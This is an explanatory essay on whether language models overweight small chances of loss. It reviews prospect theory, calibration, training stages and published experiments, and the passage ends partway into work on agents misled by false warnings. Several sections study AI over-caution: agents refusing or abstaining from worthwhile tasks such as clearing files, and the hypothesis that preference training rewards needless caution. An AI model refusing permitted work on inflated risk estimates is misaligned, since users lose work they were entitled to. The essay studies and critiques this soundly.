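# Why language models overweight small chances of loss: training, calibration or a general bias in reasoning

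## What it means to overweight a small chance of loss

A language model overweights a small chance of loss when the loss counts for more in its decision than the probability warrants. Suppose a model managing a small budget can either pay $3 for certain or face a 1% chance of losing $100 and a 99% chance of losing nothing. The gamble would cost $1 on average, so a model that pays the $3 spends three times the expected loss. That choice alone doesn't show that the model overweighted the risk. The model may have estimated the chance at more than 1%, or accepted the 1% but given it too much weight. It may also have treated a $100 loss as especially bad, answered more or less at random, or made no mistake at all.

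The benchmark here is a gamble's expected value, the sum of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For the gamble above, it is 0.01 × (−$100) + 0.99 × $0 = −$1. A risk-neutral agent always takes the option with the higher expected value, so it would pay up to $1 to avoid the gamble. The most a model will pay to avoid the gamble is its premium. If a model pays $3, its premium is at least $3. To find the exact premium, an experimenter has to vary the price until the model refuses. *LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) uses the same quantity under its usual name in economics, the certainty equivalent, which is the guaranteed gain or loss that a subject treats as equal to an uncertain one.

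### Utility, loss aversion and decision weights

People don't have to value a gamble at its expected value. In the eighteenth century, Nicolas Bernoulli described a coin-tossing game whose expected payoff is infinite, but few people would pay more than a modest sum to play. The classical solution replaces each amount of money with its utility, a number for how much the outcome matters to the person, and takes the probability-weighted sum of the utilities. If each further dollar matters less than the one before, losing $100 hurts more than a hundred times as much as losing $1, so the premium rises above $1.

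The diminishing utility of wealth adds little to what someone would pay to avoid a 1% chance of losing $100. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, a common textbook assumption, someone who owns $10,000 would pay about half a cent more than the expected loss of $1. Someone willing to pay the full $3 would have to own only about $106. *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* proves a more general result: for any concave utility function, even slight risk aversion over modest stakes implies absurd risk aversion over large ones. The utility of wealth is therefore a poor explanation of the $3 unless $100 is nearly all the person's wealth.

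Prospect theory describes how people actually choose, and it assigns value to gains and losses instead of total wealth. Its best-known part is loss aversion, which means that a loss counts for more than an equal gain, whatever its probability. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) had 25 graduate students choose repeatedly between gambles and sure amounts, and summarised the choices with a value function. A gain of x has the value x^0.88, and a loss of x has the value −λx^0.88, where λ measures loss aversion and had a median of 2.25.

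Loss aversion may not explain paying the $3, because the payment is also a loss and λ then multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels. It matters only if the model treats the $3 as an ordinary price and the $100 as a loss. Even then, with undistorted probabilities and money counted at face value, a λ of 2.25 would justify paying at most $2.25, so the model would still decline to pay $3.

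That leaves the probability. In prospect theory the value of an outcome is multiplied by a decision weight, which may differ from the outcome's probability. For a gamble with a single possible loss, the weight depends only on the probability p, and Tversky and Kahneman used this curve, the probability weighting function:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ is 1, the denominator is 1 and w(p) is simply p. When γ is below 1, the curve rises steeply near zero and flattens in the middle, so small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little. The median estimate of γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. At p = 0.01 and γ = 0.69, the numerator is 0.0417 and the denominator is 1.051, which gives a weight of about 0.040, so a 1% chance of loss gets about the weight that a 4% chance should get.

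For comparison, *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) reports a fitted γ of 0.81 for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to reason at length before they answer. With that value, the formula above gives a weight of about 0.024. The resulting premiums depend on whether one counts money at face value or applies the exponent of 0.88, which shrinks large losses relative to small ones.

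| γ | w(0.01) | Premium, money at face value | Premium, exponent 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no distortion) | 0.010 | $1.00 | $0.53 |
| 0.81 | 0.024 | $2.35 | $1.41 |
| 0.69 | 0.040 | $3.97 | $2.55 |

Someone with all the median human parameters would therefore narrowly decline to pay the $3. A model that takes money at face value would pay it if its γ were below about 0.75.

These figures are a rough guide, because Tversky and Kahneman claimed a good fit only for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, which excludes 1%. Their data at 1% are also uneven. The median subject treated a 1% chance of losing $200 as equal to a sure loss of $3, or 1.5 times the expected loss, and a 1% chance of losing $400 as equal to a sure loss of $14, or 3.5 times the expected loss. The fitted curve gives about $5 and $10. They also warned that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or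 neglect them altogether, and no smooth curve with one parameter can represent both.

### Other ways to arrive at the same payment

An inflated decision weight is only one possible explanation for why the model pays the $3. If the model believes that the chance of loss is 3% or more, paying is justified by expected value, and the error is in the model's belief. This should not happen with a stated probability, meaning one given in the prompt, though a model may distrust the number or add hazards that the prompt leaves out. Outside experiments, the probability is seldom given. An agent about to run a command on someone's server, for example, has to use an estimated probability, meaning one it has judged for itself.

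Research on human choice splits the decision into two stages, in which people first judge how probable an event is and then turn that judgement into a decision weight. Fox and Tversky (1998), in *A Belief-Based Account of Decision Under Uncertainty*, predicted choices from people's own probability judgements and their decisions in gambles with known odds. *Nonlinear Decision Weights in Choice Under Uncertainty* uses the same two stages. Errors at the two stages compound. A model that mistakes a 1% chance of loss for 2%, and then weights it with a γ of 0.69, gives the loss a weight of about 0.062 and would pay up to $6.24 to avoid it.

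The model may instead give extra weight to the loss itself. A model that treats a $100 loss as if it were $300 will also pay $3 to avoid a 1% chance of it. At a 50% chance, it would pay $150, more than the $100 at stake, which makes sense only if the loss does some harm that the dollar figure leaves out. A model with a γ of 0.69 would pay about $45 at the same odds, less than the expected loss of $50. Because the two models would pay the same amount at 1% but very different amounts at 50%, a series of choices can distinguish them, but a single choice cannot.

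The model may also have no settled preference. A model that picks either option with equal chance pays the $3 half the time, so an experimenter who asked only once would have a 50% chance of recording it as cautious. Ge and colleagues therefore asked each question ten times and fitted a parameter for decisiveness, which is near zero when choices are almost random. In gambles with stated odds, they found that three conversational models (GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-30B-Instruct) and their human subjects answered almost at random on losses.

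Decisiveness is also hard to separate from loss aversion. In a standard choice rule, the probability of paying the sure loss is 1 / (1 + e^(−bλD)), where b is decisiveness, λ is loss aversion, and D is the weighted value of the gamble's loss minus the value of the sure loss, both before loss aversion is applied. When every outcome is a loss, b and λ appear only as a product, so a strongly loss-averse model that answers erratically can produce the same data as a mildly loss-averse one that answers consistently. For this reason, Ge and colleagues dropped λ from their main analysis and fitted separate decisiveness parameters for gains and losses.

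### When caution is justified

The case for following expected value rests largely on repetition. If a model faces the $100 gamble a thousand times, independently, it can expect to lose about $1,000, give or take $300 or so, whereas paying to avoid the gamble every time costs $3,000. Losing that much would take at least thirty bad outcomes when the average is ten, which practically never happens. A policy of paying is therefore hard to defend for small stakes that recur and come out of one budget. The case for expected value is weaker if a thousand users each face the gamble once, because the good luck of the others does not compensate the ten or so who lose.

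Repetition also helps only if the agent can keep playing after a loss. An agent that loses its whole $100 budget cannot make up the loss by winning later, and neither can a company that deletes its only copy of a database. When a loss is ruinous or irreversible, it can be sensible to pay a premium well above the expected loss, as people do when they insure their houses.

So a departure from expected value is not in itself an error. Expected-utility theory lets an agent decide how bad an outcome is, but requires the outcome's influence to stay in proportion to its probability. Suppose that a model with a γ of 0.69 faces two separate 1% chances of losing $100, at most one of which can happen. If it takes money at face value, it would pay up to $3.97 to insure against each chance separately, or about $7.93 in total. It would pay only $6.24 if the same danger were described as a single 2% chance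 of losing $100. A seller of protection could therefore collect about $1.70 more by dividing the risk in two. This inconsistency is an error no matter how much the model dislikes the loss. Over-caution, which means declining an action or a bet whose benefits outweigh its risks on the stated values, is a broader complaint and can come from any of the faults above.

### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between estimated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a model gives each of 1,000 proposed actions a 1% chance of causing harm, and about ten of them do, its estimates are well calibrated at that level. If only two do, it has overestimated the danger fivefold. A single event can't show whether a 1% estimate was right, because either outcome is compatible with it, and at such low probabilities even a thousand cases give only a rough answer. A model that gave every action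 the same 1% would also pass this test, even though it couldn't tell harmless actions from reckless ones. Because calibration describes a model's estimates rather than its choices, a perfectly calibrated model can still overweight a small chance of loss if it gives its accurate 1% the weight of 4% when deciding what to do.

### The stages of training

The main candidates for the source of a model's habits with risk are the stages of its training. Developers first train a base model only to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of mostly human writing. They don't instruct it about risk at this stage, but it learns whatever regularities help with prediction, including people's habits with money and danger. Ross and colleagues begin their study from the possibility that biases in the text pass into the model in this way. Since a base model continues documents and does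 not reliably answer questions, an experimenter has to write the $100 choice as a passage whose next words reveal the decision.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training on example answers written by people or other models. The model still learns to predict text, but from a far smaller and more selective set, so the manner of the examples can strongly influence its answers. If the examples habitually recommend the extended warranty, the model may learn to recommend it whatever the price.

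Preference training uses judgements of which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a second model to those judgements, then adjusts the language model to score well by it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the second model and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Raters might penalise reckless answers more than needlessly careful ones, because recklessness is easy to see when comparing answers, while the harm from excessive caution, such as wasted money or an unfinished task, seldom is. That would teach the model to choose the safe option even when the odds favour taking the risk.

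Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on tasks such as mathematics problems, using a program to check the answers instead of relying on opinions about them. Training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This may well make a model more likely to multiply 0.01 by $100 and compare the result with $3. But the model won't necessarily act on the comparison, because the program can check the multiplication but not the model's attitude to risk. Researchers can find out what each training stage changed by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at successive stages. Ge and colleagues did this with open models after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

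### Where a tendency comes from and what it changes

Where a tendency comes from and which part of the decision it alters are separate questions, and a grid can show both. Its entries are hypotheses about what each stage might do.

| Origin | Estimated probability | Decision weight | Cost set on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-model training | Writers report accidents more often than uneventful days, so accidents seem common | The text records people's own overweighting of small chances | The text dwells on losses more than on equal gains |
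| SFT | Example answers mention remote hazards as if they were likely | Example answers advise paying to remove a risk, even at known poor odds | Example answers put safety ahead of savings |
| Preference training | Raters favour answers that describe the danger as greater | Raters favour the safe option even when the prompt states the odds | Raters punish harm far more than needless caution |
| RLVR | Forecasting tasks with known results could correct the estimates | Practice in calculation could bring weights closer to probabilities | Little direct effect, unless the tasks put a price on losses |

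The three proposed causes fit into this grid in different ways. "Training" refers to the rows, and it is an incomplete explanation until we specify which column the training changed. "Calibration" refers to the column of estimated probabilities. A general bias in reasoning about probabilities belongs in the column of decision weights, and it should distort small chances of gain as well as loss. Tversky and Kahneman found this pattern in people. At probabilities of 10% or less, their subjects were risk-averse in 80% of choices about losses and risk-seeking in 78% of choices about gains. A model that was risk-averse about unlikely losses but not risk-seeking about unlikely gains would need a narrower explanation.

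A model's caution can therefore come from both training and poor calibration, if preference training inflated its estimates. Feedback on how often harm occurs can correct those estimates, but it won't help a model that already estimates the chance at 1% and still pays the $3. As long as the model uses the probability given in the prompt, the $100 example can't detect inflated estimates, which makes it a good test of whether the model gives too much weight to a correct one.

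## Measuring the effect with gambles whose odds are stated

If a model will pay much more than the expected loss to avoid a gamble when the prompt states the odds, and it has used the stated number, the cause must be how it weights the chance or how it values the money. To find out which, an experimenter has to select the gambles, ask for choices or prices, repeat each question, fit a mathematical model of the decision, and check whether the fit can be trusted. Published experiments have mostly gone wrong in selecting the gambles and checking the fit.

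### From a premium to a decision weight

Take the 1% chance of losing $100. The experimenter offers to remove it at a range of prices, say from 50 cents to $8, each in a fresh conversation, and looks for the price that the model pays half the time. That price is the premium, C. At that point, paying C and facing a chance p of losing L have the same value to the model, which in prospect theory means

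λ × C^σ = w(p) × λ × L^σ

Here σ is the exponent applied to money, which was 0.88 in Tversky and Kahneman's fit. Loss aversion, λ, appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

C = L × w(p)^(1/σ)

Loss aversion alone therefore can't explain an excessive premium here, but the decision weight and σ both affect the premium, and a premium can't separate them. A premium of $3 implies that the 1% chance got a weight of 3% if σ is 1, 4.6% if σ is 0.88, and 12% if σ is 0.6. Raising the stakes doesn't separate them either, because under this formula the premium stays the same fraction of the loss.

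A set of gambles in which the probability never changes does help. Suppose one option loses $50 with a 25% chance and $20 otherwise, while the other loses X with a 25% chance and $10 otherwise. The experimenter raises X until the model is indifferent, then replaces the $50 with that amount and repeats the exercise. A model that follows expected value will be indifferent at $80 and then at $110. A model that overweights the 25% chance will become indifferent after smaller increases, but the increases will still be equal if it values losses in proportion to their size. Unequal increases therefore show that σ differs from 1, whatever weight the model gives to the 25% chance.

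Each question also needs many answers. An observed rate of 50% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points with ten answers and about 3 with 256. The order of the options needs to vary too, since Ge and colleagues found that it strongly influenced conversational models.

Fitting then means finding the parameters whose predicted choice rates are closest to the observed ones. If several values of γ fit about equally well, the experiment has not identified γ, even if the fit is close.

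### Estimates from 2024

Early results pointed towards overweighting. In a 2024 experiment, ChatGPT-4.0-Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro answered a multiple-choice list of gambles with no surrounding story. They were generally averse to risk and losses and tended to overweight small probabilities, though the strength of each tendency varied considerably between models. Ross and colleagues also found overweighting that year. These results are a poor guide to current systems, because developers have since replaced the models several times and many newer ones work through a calculation before answering.

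### What three pairs of gambles can show

Ge and colleagues ran a much broader comparison, with 20 models and 360 people in the United States. Seven of the models were commercial systems they classed as frontier models, and the rest were open models, including copies saved during training. All of them faced the same three pairs of gambles.

| Pair | Option A | Option B | Higher expected value, as gains |
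|---|---|---|---|
| Near tie | 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | A ($33.00 against $32.64) |
| Sure amount | 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | A ($4,000 against $3,500) |
| Long shot | 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | B ($0.80 against $0.70) |

Each pair also had a version where the amounts were losses, which made the other option the better one. The researchers also swapped the order of the options and asked for no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a brief mathematical one. These variations produced 36 prompts with stated odds. In a separate test, the researchers showed models lists of past outcomes instead of odds.

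The fits to the choices with stated odds look like evidence of a widespread bias:

| Subject | γ | 95% interval for γ | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.81 | 1.14 to 1.22 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.81 | 0.80 to 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 0.81 to 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.79 to 0.81 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.82 | 0.81 to 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.89 | 0.81 to 4.61 | 0.93 |
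| GPT-4.1 | 2.17 | 1.33 to 2.48 | 0.79 |
| People | 0.79 | 0.01 to 2.21 | 0.87 |

The results, taken at face value, show six of the seven frontier models overweighting small chances about as much as people do. But the choices of the three reasoning models among them (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected value, compared with 0.14 for people. It would be odd if the same distortion of probabilities produced such different choices.

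The arithmetic of the three pairs explains the puzzle. A decision-maker with no randomness follows expected value in every pair, for gains and losses alike, if these three conditions hold:

w(0.33) × 100^σ > w(0.34) × 96^σ

w(0.80) × 5,000^σ > 3,500^σ

w(0.20) × 4^σ > w(0.10) × 7^σ

For any γ of about 0.79 or more, some σ satisfies all three conditions. A model that always picks the higher expected value could therefore have a γ of 0.8, 1 or 2, and its choices on these gambles would not show which. The published values of γ and σ satisfy the conditions for all six models with a γ between 0.80 and 0.89, though only narrowly for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. So the curves that supposedly show these models distorting probabilities rank every option as expected value does. The fit treats the models' departures from that ranking as randomness.

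The data constrain γ only weakly, as the estimates for GPT-5.1 show. The main fit gives 0.81, a second version of prospect theory fitted to the same choices gives 1.16, and a restricted version with decisiveness fixed at 1 gives 1.34. The researchers calculated the 95% interval in the table by simulating new choices from the fitted model and estimating γ again each time. That interval runs from 1.14 to 1.22, so it excludes the estimate of 0.81 used to generate the simulations.

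The value of 1.16 also appears for the Olmo-3 Think models, open reasoning models whose choices the fit reproduces almost perfectly. It may come from the researchers' cap of 1,000 on decisiveness. If they scaled the payoffs within each pair, an undistorted agent at the cap would choose the better gain in the near tie about 97% of the time. Setting γ to 1.16 and σ to 1.33 raises this to 99.6%. Distorted values would then give a better fit for a model that always made the right choice, even though it had no distortion.

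These alternatives have very different implications for a 1% chance of losing $100:

| γ | σ | Range of σ that follows expected value in all three pairs | Weight on a 1% chance | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.024 | $1.34 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 to 1.24 | 0.010 | $1.00 |
| 1.16 | 1.33 | 0.87 to 1.48 | 0.005 | $1.81 |

The model in the last row underweights the 1% chance but would pay the most to avoid it, because its σ is above 1. A $100 loss then counts for more than 100 times as much as a $1 loss, which outweighs the low decision weight. Calling a model an overweighter because its γ is below 1 can therefore mislead readers about how much it would pay.

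All three premiums are extrapolations, because the smallest probability in the experiment was 10% and no model was tested on a 1% chance. At 10%, the two distorted curves already differ by about a factor of two, with weights of 0.142 and 0.072.

People and GPT-4.1 answered almost at random on losses, so their γ is based on gains alone and doesn't measure how they weight a chance of loss. For people, γ is also 0.13 under the second version of prospect theory, instead of 0.79. Ge and colleagues acknowledge the problem and advise readers to rely on robust qualitative comparisons rather than the exact values.

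When researchers stated the odds, reasoning models mostly chose the option with the higher expected value and hardly reacted to the order of the options or to a switch between gains and losses. Conversational models reacted strongly to both, and most came closer to maximizing expected value when the prompt asked for a one-sentence explanation than when it asked for none. The researchers attribute the difference between the two groups mainly to training in mathematical reasoning. But a model whose answer depends on which option comes first is inconsistent, which is different from consistently overweighting small chances of loss.

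### Loss aversion measured at even odds

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, estimated λ for nine models trained as assistants. In each of 30 simulated runs, each model made 90 choices between a gamble and a sure amount, with stakes from £0.20 to £12. A third of the choices involved only gains, a third involved only losses, and a third offered a gamble that could win or lose. The estimates of λ come from this last group, because only these choices set a gain against a loss.

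The models showed little loss aversion. Human estimates of λ are usually around 2, while the models' ranged from 0.88 for GPT-4o-mini to 1.59 for Llama 4 Maverick, with the other seven between 1.03 and 1.19. The estimate of 1.59 is doubtful because every version of prospect theory fitted Llama 4 Maverick's choices badly.

The experiment did not estimate γ. Every gamble had 50:50 odds, and the fitted models used the 50% without weighting it. A weighting curve can't be estimated from a single probability, so the low loss aversion at even odds is compatible with any weighting of a 1% chance.

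Prospect theory can also fit the choices well for an uninteresting reason. When the gamble and the sure amount had equal expected values, most of the models usually took the sure amount. This preference doesn't lower expected value, but it makes prospect theory fit better than a model that is indifferent between equal options. In a second task, about buying stocks, GPT-5-nano nearly always maximised expected value. It also declined all 184 gambles, out of 1,350, whose possible gain equalled their possible loss. Its fitted λ was 1.106, with an interval of 1.101 to 1.115. The interval is narrow, but any λ slightly above 1 would have reproduced the refusals. Marks and Vollberg rightly declined to interpret the number, as they did whenever the fitted model predicted at least 98% of choices. A similar rule would have ruled out reading a bias into GPT-5.1's γ.

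The estimates also depended on how the choices were presented. In the gambling task, Kimi K2.5's λ was 1.07 when each choice came in its own prompt, 1.18 when the prompt included its earlier answers, and 1.28 when all the choices came in one list. These values come from fits to all the choices, so they also reflect how consistently the model chose between losses.

When asked how separate outcomes would feel, eight of the nine models rated gains more intensely than equal losses, the opposite of loss aversion. This asymmetry largely disappeared when the models made choices, so their ratings can't replace measuring how much they give up to avoid losses.

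### Fits that change with the wording

*Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used a richer set of gambles. Seven models answered 35 established lottery questions, 256 times each. In 28 of the questions, both options offered only gains, with probabilities of 10%, 30%, 70% or 90%, and the models' answers to these determined γ. The other seven questions were 50:50 gambles with both gains and losses, and the answers to those determined λ.

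The estimates of γ ran from 0.58 for Mistral-7B to 3.65 for Qwen2.5-7B. Gemini 2.5 Flash was at 0.81 and GPT-5-Mini at 2.89, so Gemini appeared to overweight small chances and GPT-5-Mini to underweight them heavily. But the prompts required the open models to reply without reasoning, and allowed the other two to reason but not to calculate expected values. The researchers wanted quick, intuitive answers of the kind that economists ask of people. The results may apply to a model that answers immediately, but they provide little evidence about one that is free to calculate expected values.

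Wang and colleagues also checked whether prospect theory described the choices. Its predicted choice rates had to be off by no more than 20 percentage points on average and to beat random guessing by a minimum margin. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B failed both tests, so the estimates of 0.75 and 0.90 for these models are not evidence of mild overweighting.

Even when a model passes the tests, its fitted parameters may not be meaningful. Qwen2.5-7B passed with an average error of under 5 points, yet its γ was 3.65 and its λ was 0.01, the lowest value the search allowed. The choice rule had no separate parameter for how consistently the model answers, so σ had to represent both that and how the model values money. An error in σ can then cause an error in γ.

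The researchers next replaced the percentages with phrases such as "very unlikely" and "almost certain". They matched each phrase to a percentage for each model by having it choose between the phrase and stated percentages until it favoured neither. They then repeated the lotteries with these phrases for the five open models. With phrases in both options, γ rose from 0.75 to 1.48 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.58 to 1.33 for Mistral-7B and from 0.90 to 1.74 for Qwen2.5-14B. All three went from apparent overweighting to apparent underweighting. For Qwen2.5-32B, γ fell from 0.87 to 0.66.

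Part of this instability may come from the choice of phrases. For Qwen2.5-32B, "somewhat likely" replaced 10%, although the model treated the phrase as about 46%. The researchers scaled each pair of phrases so that their probabilities added up to 100%, which lowered that figure to 32%. After the same scaling, the phrases that replaced 10% came to about 26% for Llama-3.1-8B and 22% for Mistral-7B. The worded lotteries therefore never gave these three models a small probability, so a change in their γ can't show how they treat one. Qwen2.5-14B is a better test, because its phrase for 10% came to about 11% and its γ still nearly doubled.

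Even the numerical version couldn't have measured the effect directly, because every question used to determine γ was about gains. None of these three experiments offered a model a gamble with a stated chance of loss below 10%.

### When choices and prices disagree

An experimenter can ask a model whether it would pay $3 to avoid a gamble, or how much it would pay at most. If the model had settled preferences, both questions would imply the same premium. A preregistered experiment from May 2026 tested for this kind of consistency in 25,920 calls to Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5.

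Its main gambles came in 28 pairs, each with a likely small payoff and a less likely larger one. In separate calls, a model chose between the two gambles and named a selling price for each. If c is the share of calls in which it chose the likely payoff, and v is the probability that it priced the likely payoff higher, with ties split evenly, then the rate of disagreement is

c × (1 − v) + (1 − c) × v

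If a model chose the likely payoff 80% of the time but priced it higher only 35% of the time, and the two were independent, its choices and prices would disagree in 59% of cases (0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35). Across the four models, choices and prices disagreed in 48.4% of cases at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest.

At the lowest settings, models chose the likely payoff but put a higher price on the unlikely one in 38.9% of cases, and did the reverse in only 9.5%. This imbalance shows that the 48.4% disagreement is not mere noise, even though two sets of random answers would disagree half the time. Pairing the answers to agree as often as possible would still have left 34.2% in disagreement at the lowest settings and 27.1% at the highest. Models were much more consistent when one gamble was plainly better than the other.

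People make the same reversal, and one explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the dollar amounts, while choosing draws attention to the odds. An estimate of γ based on prices could make a model seem to overweight unlikely gains much more than it does when choosing. The same might happen with losses. If so, a model that says it would pay at most $3 to avoid the $100 gamble might still refuse to pay $2 to remove it.

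### A checklist for claiming the effect

Before claiming that a model overweights a small chance of loss when the odds are stated, an experimenter should:

- Offer losses at probabilities such as 0.1%, 1% and 5%, with some larger ones for comparison, and set prices both below and above the expected loss.
- Include gains at the same probabilities, since a general distortion should affect both.
- Measure σ with gambles that hold the probability fixed, or report how the decision weight changes across plausible values of σ.
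- Estimate λ only from gambles that set gains against losses, and never use it to explain a premium when both options are losses.
- Ask each question in a fresh conversation, in both orders and in several wordings, and repeat it often enough to locate the price at which the model switches.
- Collect both choices and prices, and report them separately if they disagree.
- Record whether the model could reason or calculate before answering.
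- Exclude ties in expected value from the main fit, because a harmless preference for the sure option can look like a bias.
- Run a simulated agent that always follows expected value through the same analysis, and discard the design if it does not recover a γ close to 1.
- Report every value of γ that fits about as well as the best one, and treat a parameter at the edge of its permitted range as unmeasured.
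- Test the fitted curve on gambles left out of the fit, against a simpler model with undistorted probabilities and random error.
- State the premium in dollars next to the expected loss, so that readers can see the size of the effect without relying on γ.

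## Looking for the effect in agents that judge the risk themselves

When an agent is asked to clear old files from a server, the prompt usually doesn't state the odds or the stakes. The agent has to judge how likely someone is to still need one of the files, and how much the loss would matter. A model deciding whether to answer a medical question or leave it to a doctor has to make the same kind of estimates. Its refusal depends on its estimates of the probability and the cost and on the weight it gives to each, but an observer sees only the refusal.

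### The threshold for acting

Let p be the chance that an action does harm, B the benefit if it does none, and C the cost if it does. Suppose that declining gains nothing and costs nothing. The expected value of acting is (1 − p)B − pC, so an agent that follows expected value acts only if

(1 − p)B > pC

Dividing both sides by pB turns this into a limit on the ratio of cost to benefit:

C / B < (1 − p) / p

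At p = 1% the limit is 99, so an agent that estimates a 1% chance of harm, decides by expected value and still refuses must judge the harm to be at least 99 times as large as the benefit.

Suppose clearing the files saves $5 and losing a needed file costs $200. At a 1% chance of harm, acting is worth $4.95 − $2.00 = $2.95 on average, so refusing is a mistake. But an agent that put the chance at 2.5% would be right to refuse, given its estimate.

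Loss aversion also matters here because acting means weighing a possible gain against a possible loss. It cancelled out in the earlier choice between a sure loss and a risky one. The table shows when different agents would refuse if the true chance of harm were 1%. It uses Tversky and Kahneman's median human parameters and counts money at face value.

| The agent | Refuses once harm costs more than |
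|---|---|
| Follows expected value | 99 times the benefit |
| Counts losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains | 44 times |
| Estimates the chance of harm at 4% | 24 times |
| Weights probabilities as people do | 23 times |
| Weights probabilities as people do and counts losses 2.25 times as heavily | 10 times |

An agent that overestimates the probability of a loss and one that gives that probability too much weight in its decision will have almost the same threshold for refusing. Even a long series of refusals, with the agent giving up different amounts, wouldn't let an experimenter tell the two apart without also knowing the agent's own probability estimate.

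Agents can often ask the user before acting. If a question costs the user k and settles whether the action is safe, asking is worth (1 − p)B − k, and it beats acting whenever k is less than pC. In the file example pC is $2, so the agent should ask if the interruption costs the user less than $2. Asking is therefore much weaker evidence of excessive caution than refusing outright, yet experiments on agents often score the two alike.

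### Questions with a stated penalty

One way to narrow the possibilities is to state the gains and losses, so that the model has to judge only how likely it is to be wrong. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) did this with multiple-choice questions in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*. They told each model how many points it would gain for a right answer and lose for a wrong one, and that declining would score zero.

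If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 8, answering has a positive expected score only when the model is at least 89% sure. That threshold falls to 11% if a right answer earns 8 points and a wrong one loses 1. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model should answer every question under the second rule. The table shows how often three models from 2024 declined graduate-level science questions.

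| Points for right / wrong | Best policy | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / −1 | Always decline | 7% | 42% | 6% |
| 1 / −8 | Decline unless 89% sure | 6% | 22% | 5% |
| 1 / −4 | Decline unless 80% sure | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| 4 / −1 | Always answer | 4% | 6% | 5% |
| 8 / −1 | Always answer | 3% | 6% | 3% |
| 1 / 0 | Always answer | 1% | 2% | 2% |

When errors were heavily penalized, the models answered far too often. GPT-4o's scores imply that it got only about half of these questions right when it had to answer. When told that it would lose 8 points for an error, it still answered 94% of them and averaged about −3.2 points a question, while declining every question would have scored zero.

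When the penalty for a wrong answer was small, the models sometimes declined to answer even though answering was always the better choice. Overweighting small chances of loss would lead to this, but the effect is small. The models also declined 1% or 2% of questions when there was no penalty, so the penalty explains at most about 4 percentage points of the refusals at small penalties.

The models could reason about the same payoffs when the odds were obvious. Wu and colleagues replaced the science question with four boxes, one of which held a prize, and the models then declined 93% to 100% of the time when opening a box was a losing bet. For a later version of *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, the researchers read 100 of the models' written justifications for each task. The models calculated an expected value in 95 of the justifications for the gambles but in only 4 of those for the science questions.

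One justification that included no calculation looks just like overweighting a small chance of loss. The model was 95% confident and faced a penalty of 8 points for a wrong answer, so answering was worth 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 points on average. Yet it concluded that the potential loss outweighed the potential gain. For that to be true, the 5% chance of error would have to count as more than 11%, or the 8-point penalty as more than 19 points. A model can therefore reason this way, but the refusal rates show that the opposite error was much more common.

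Wu and colleagues also split the task into three prompts, for an answer, then a confidence level, then a decision. With a penalty of 8 points, the average score of six models on the science questions rose from −3.47 to −1.31. But the procedure made models decline more often even when declining could only lose them points. With 4 points for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.118, compared with 0.246 when it had no option to decline.

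These results have limited bearing on rare harms. The models were often wrong, so most of their mistakes involved a large chance of loss, and all the models are now old. Two early reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also scored better with the three separate prompts.

### A walk along a cliff

In *Human and AI differences in decision making under risk* (Velez, 2026), a language model's caution resembled that of an agent built to overweight small probabilities. In the experiment, agents crossed a grid of four rows and eight columns with a cliff along the bottom edge. They lost 1 point for each step and 30 for a fall. At every step, wind had a 10% chance of pushing the agent one row towards the cliff. Higher rows were safer but took more steps.

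Velez compared the language model with two reinforcement learners, programs that improve by trial and error. The first learned to maximise its average score and took the middle route 57% of the time. The second learned to maximise the value that prospect theory assigns to the score, using the parameters Tversky and Kahneman estimated for people. It took the safest route 58% of the time without loss aversion and 79% with it (λ = 2.25). The language model took the safest route 70% of the time, between the two versions of the second learner.

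The resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks, because the safest route's expected score is only slightly lower than the middle route's. Without discounting, and with an agent that corrects its course after each gust, the expected score under these rules is about −14.2 for the middle route, −14.6 for the safest one and −21 for the one beside the cliff. A slight preference for safety or imprecise arithmetic would be enough to make an agent give up 0.4 points. The experiment would be more informative if the safest route scored several points lower than the middle one.

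Velez doesn't name the language model, and describes two further versions of the task without giving the model's figures in the text of the post. The result is best treated as a reason to run a larger experiment with other prices for safety.

### Warnings and needless abstention

Agents that work with documents often have to decide how much to believe a warning. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) measured how three models responded to false warnings. The tasks came from a benchmark of paired tasks in *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In each pair, the agent should finish one task, while the other has a single change that gives it a reason to stop.

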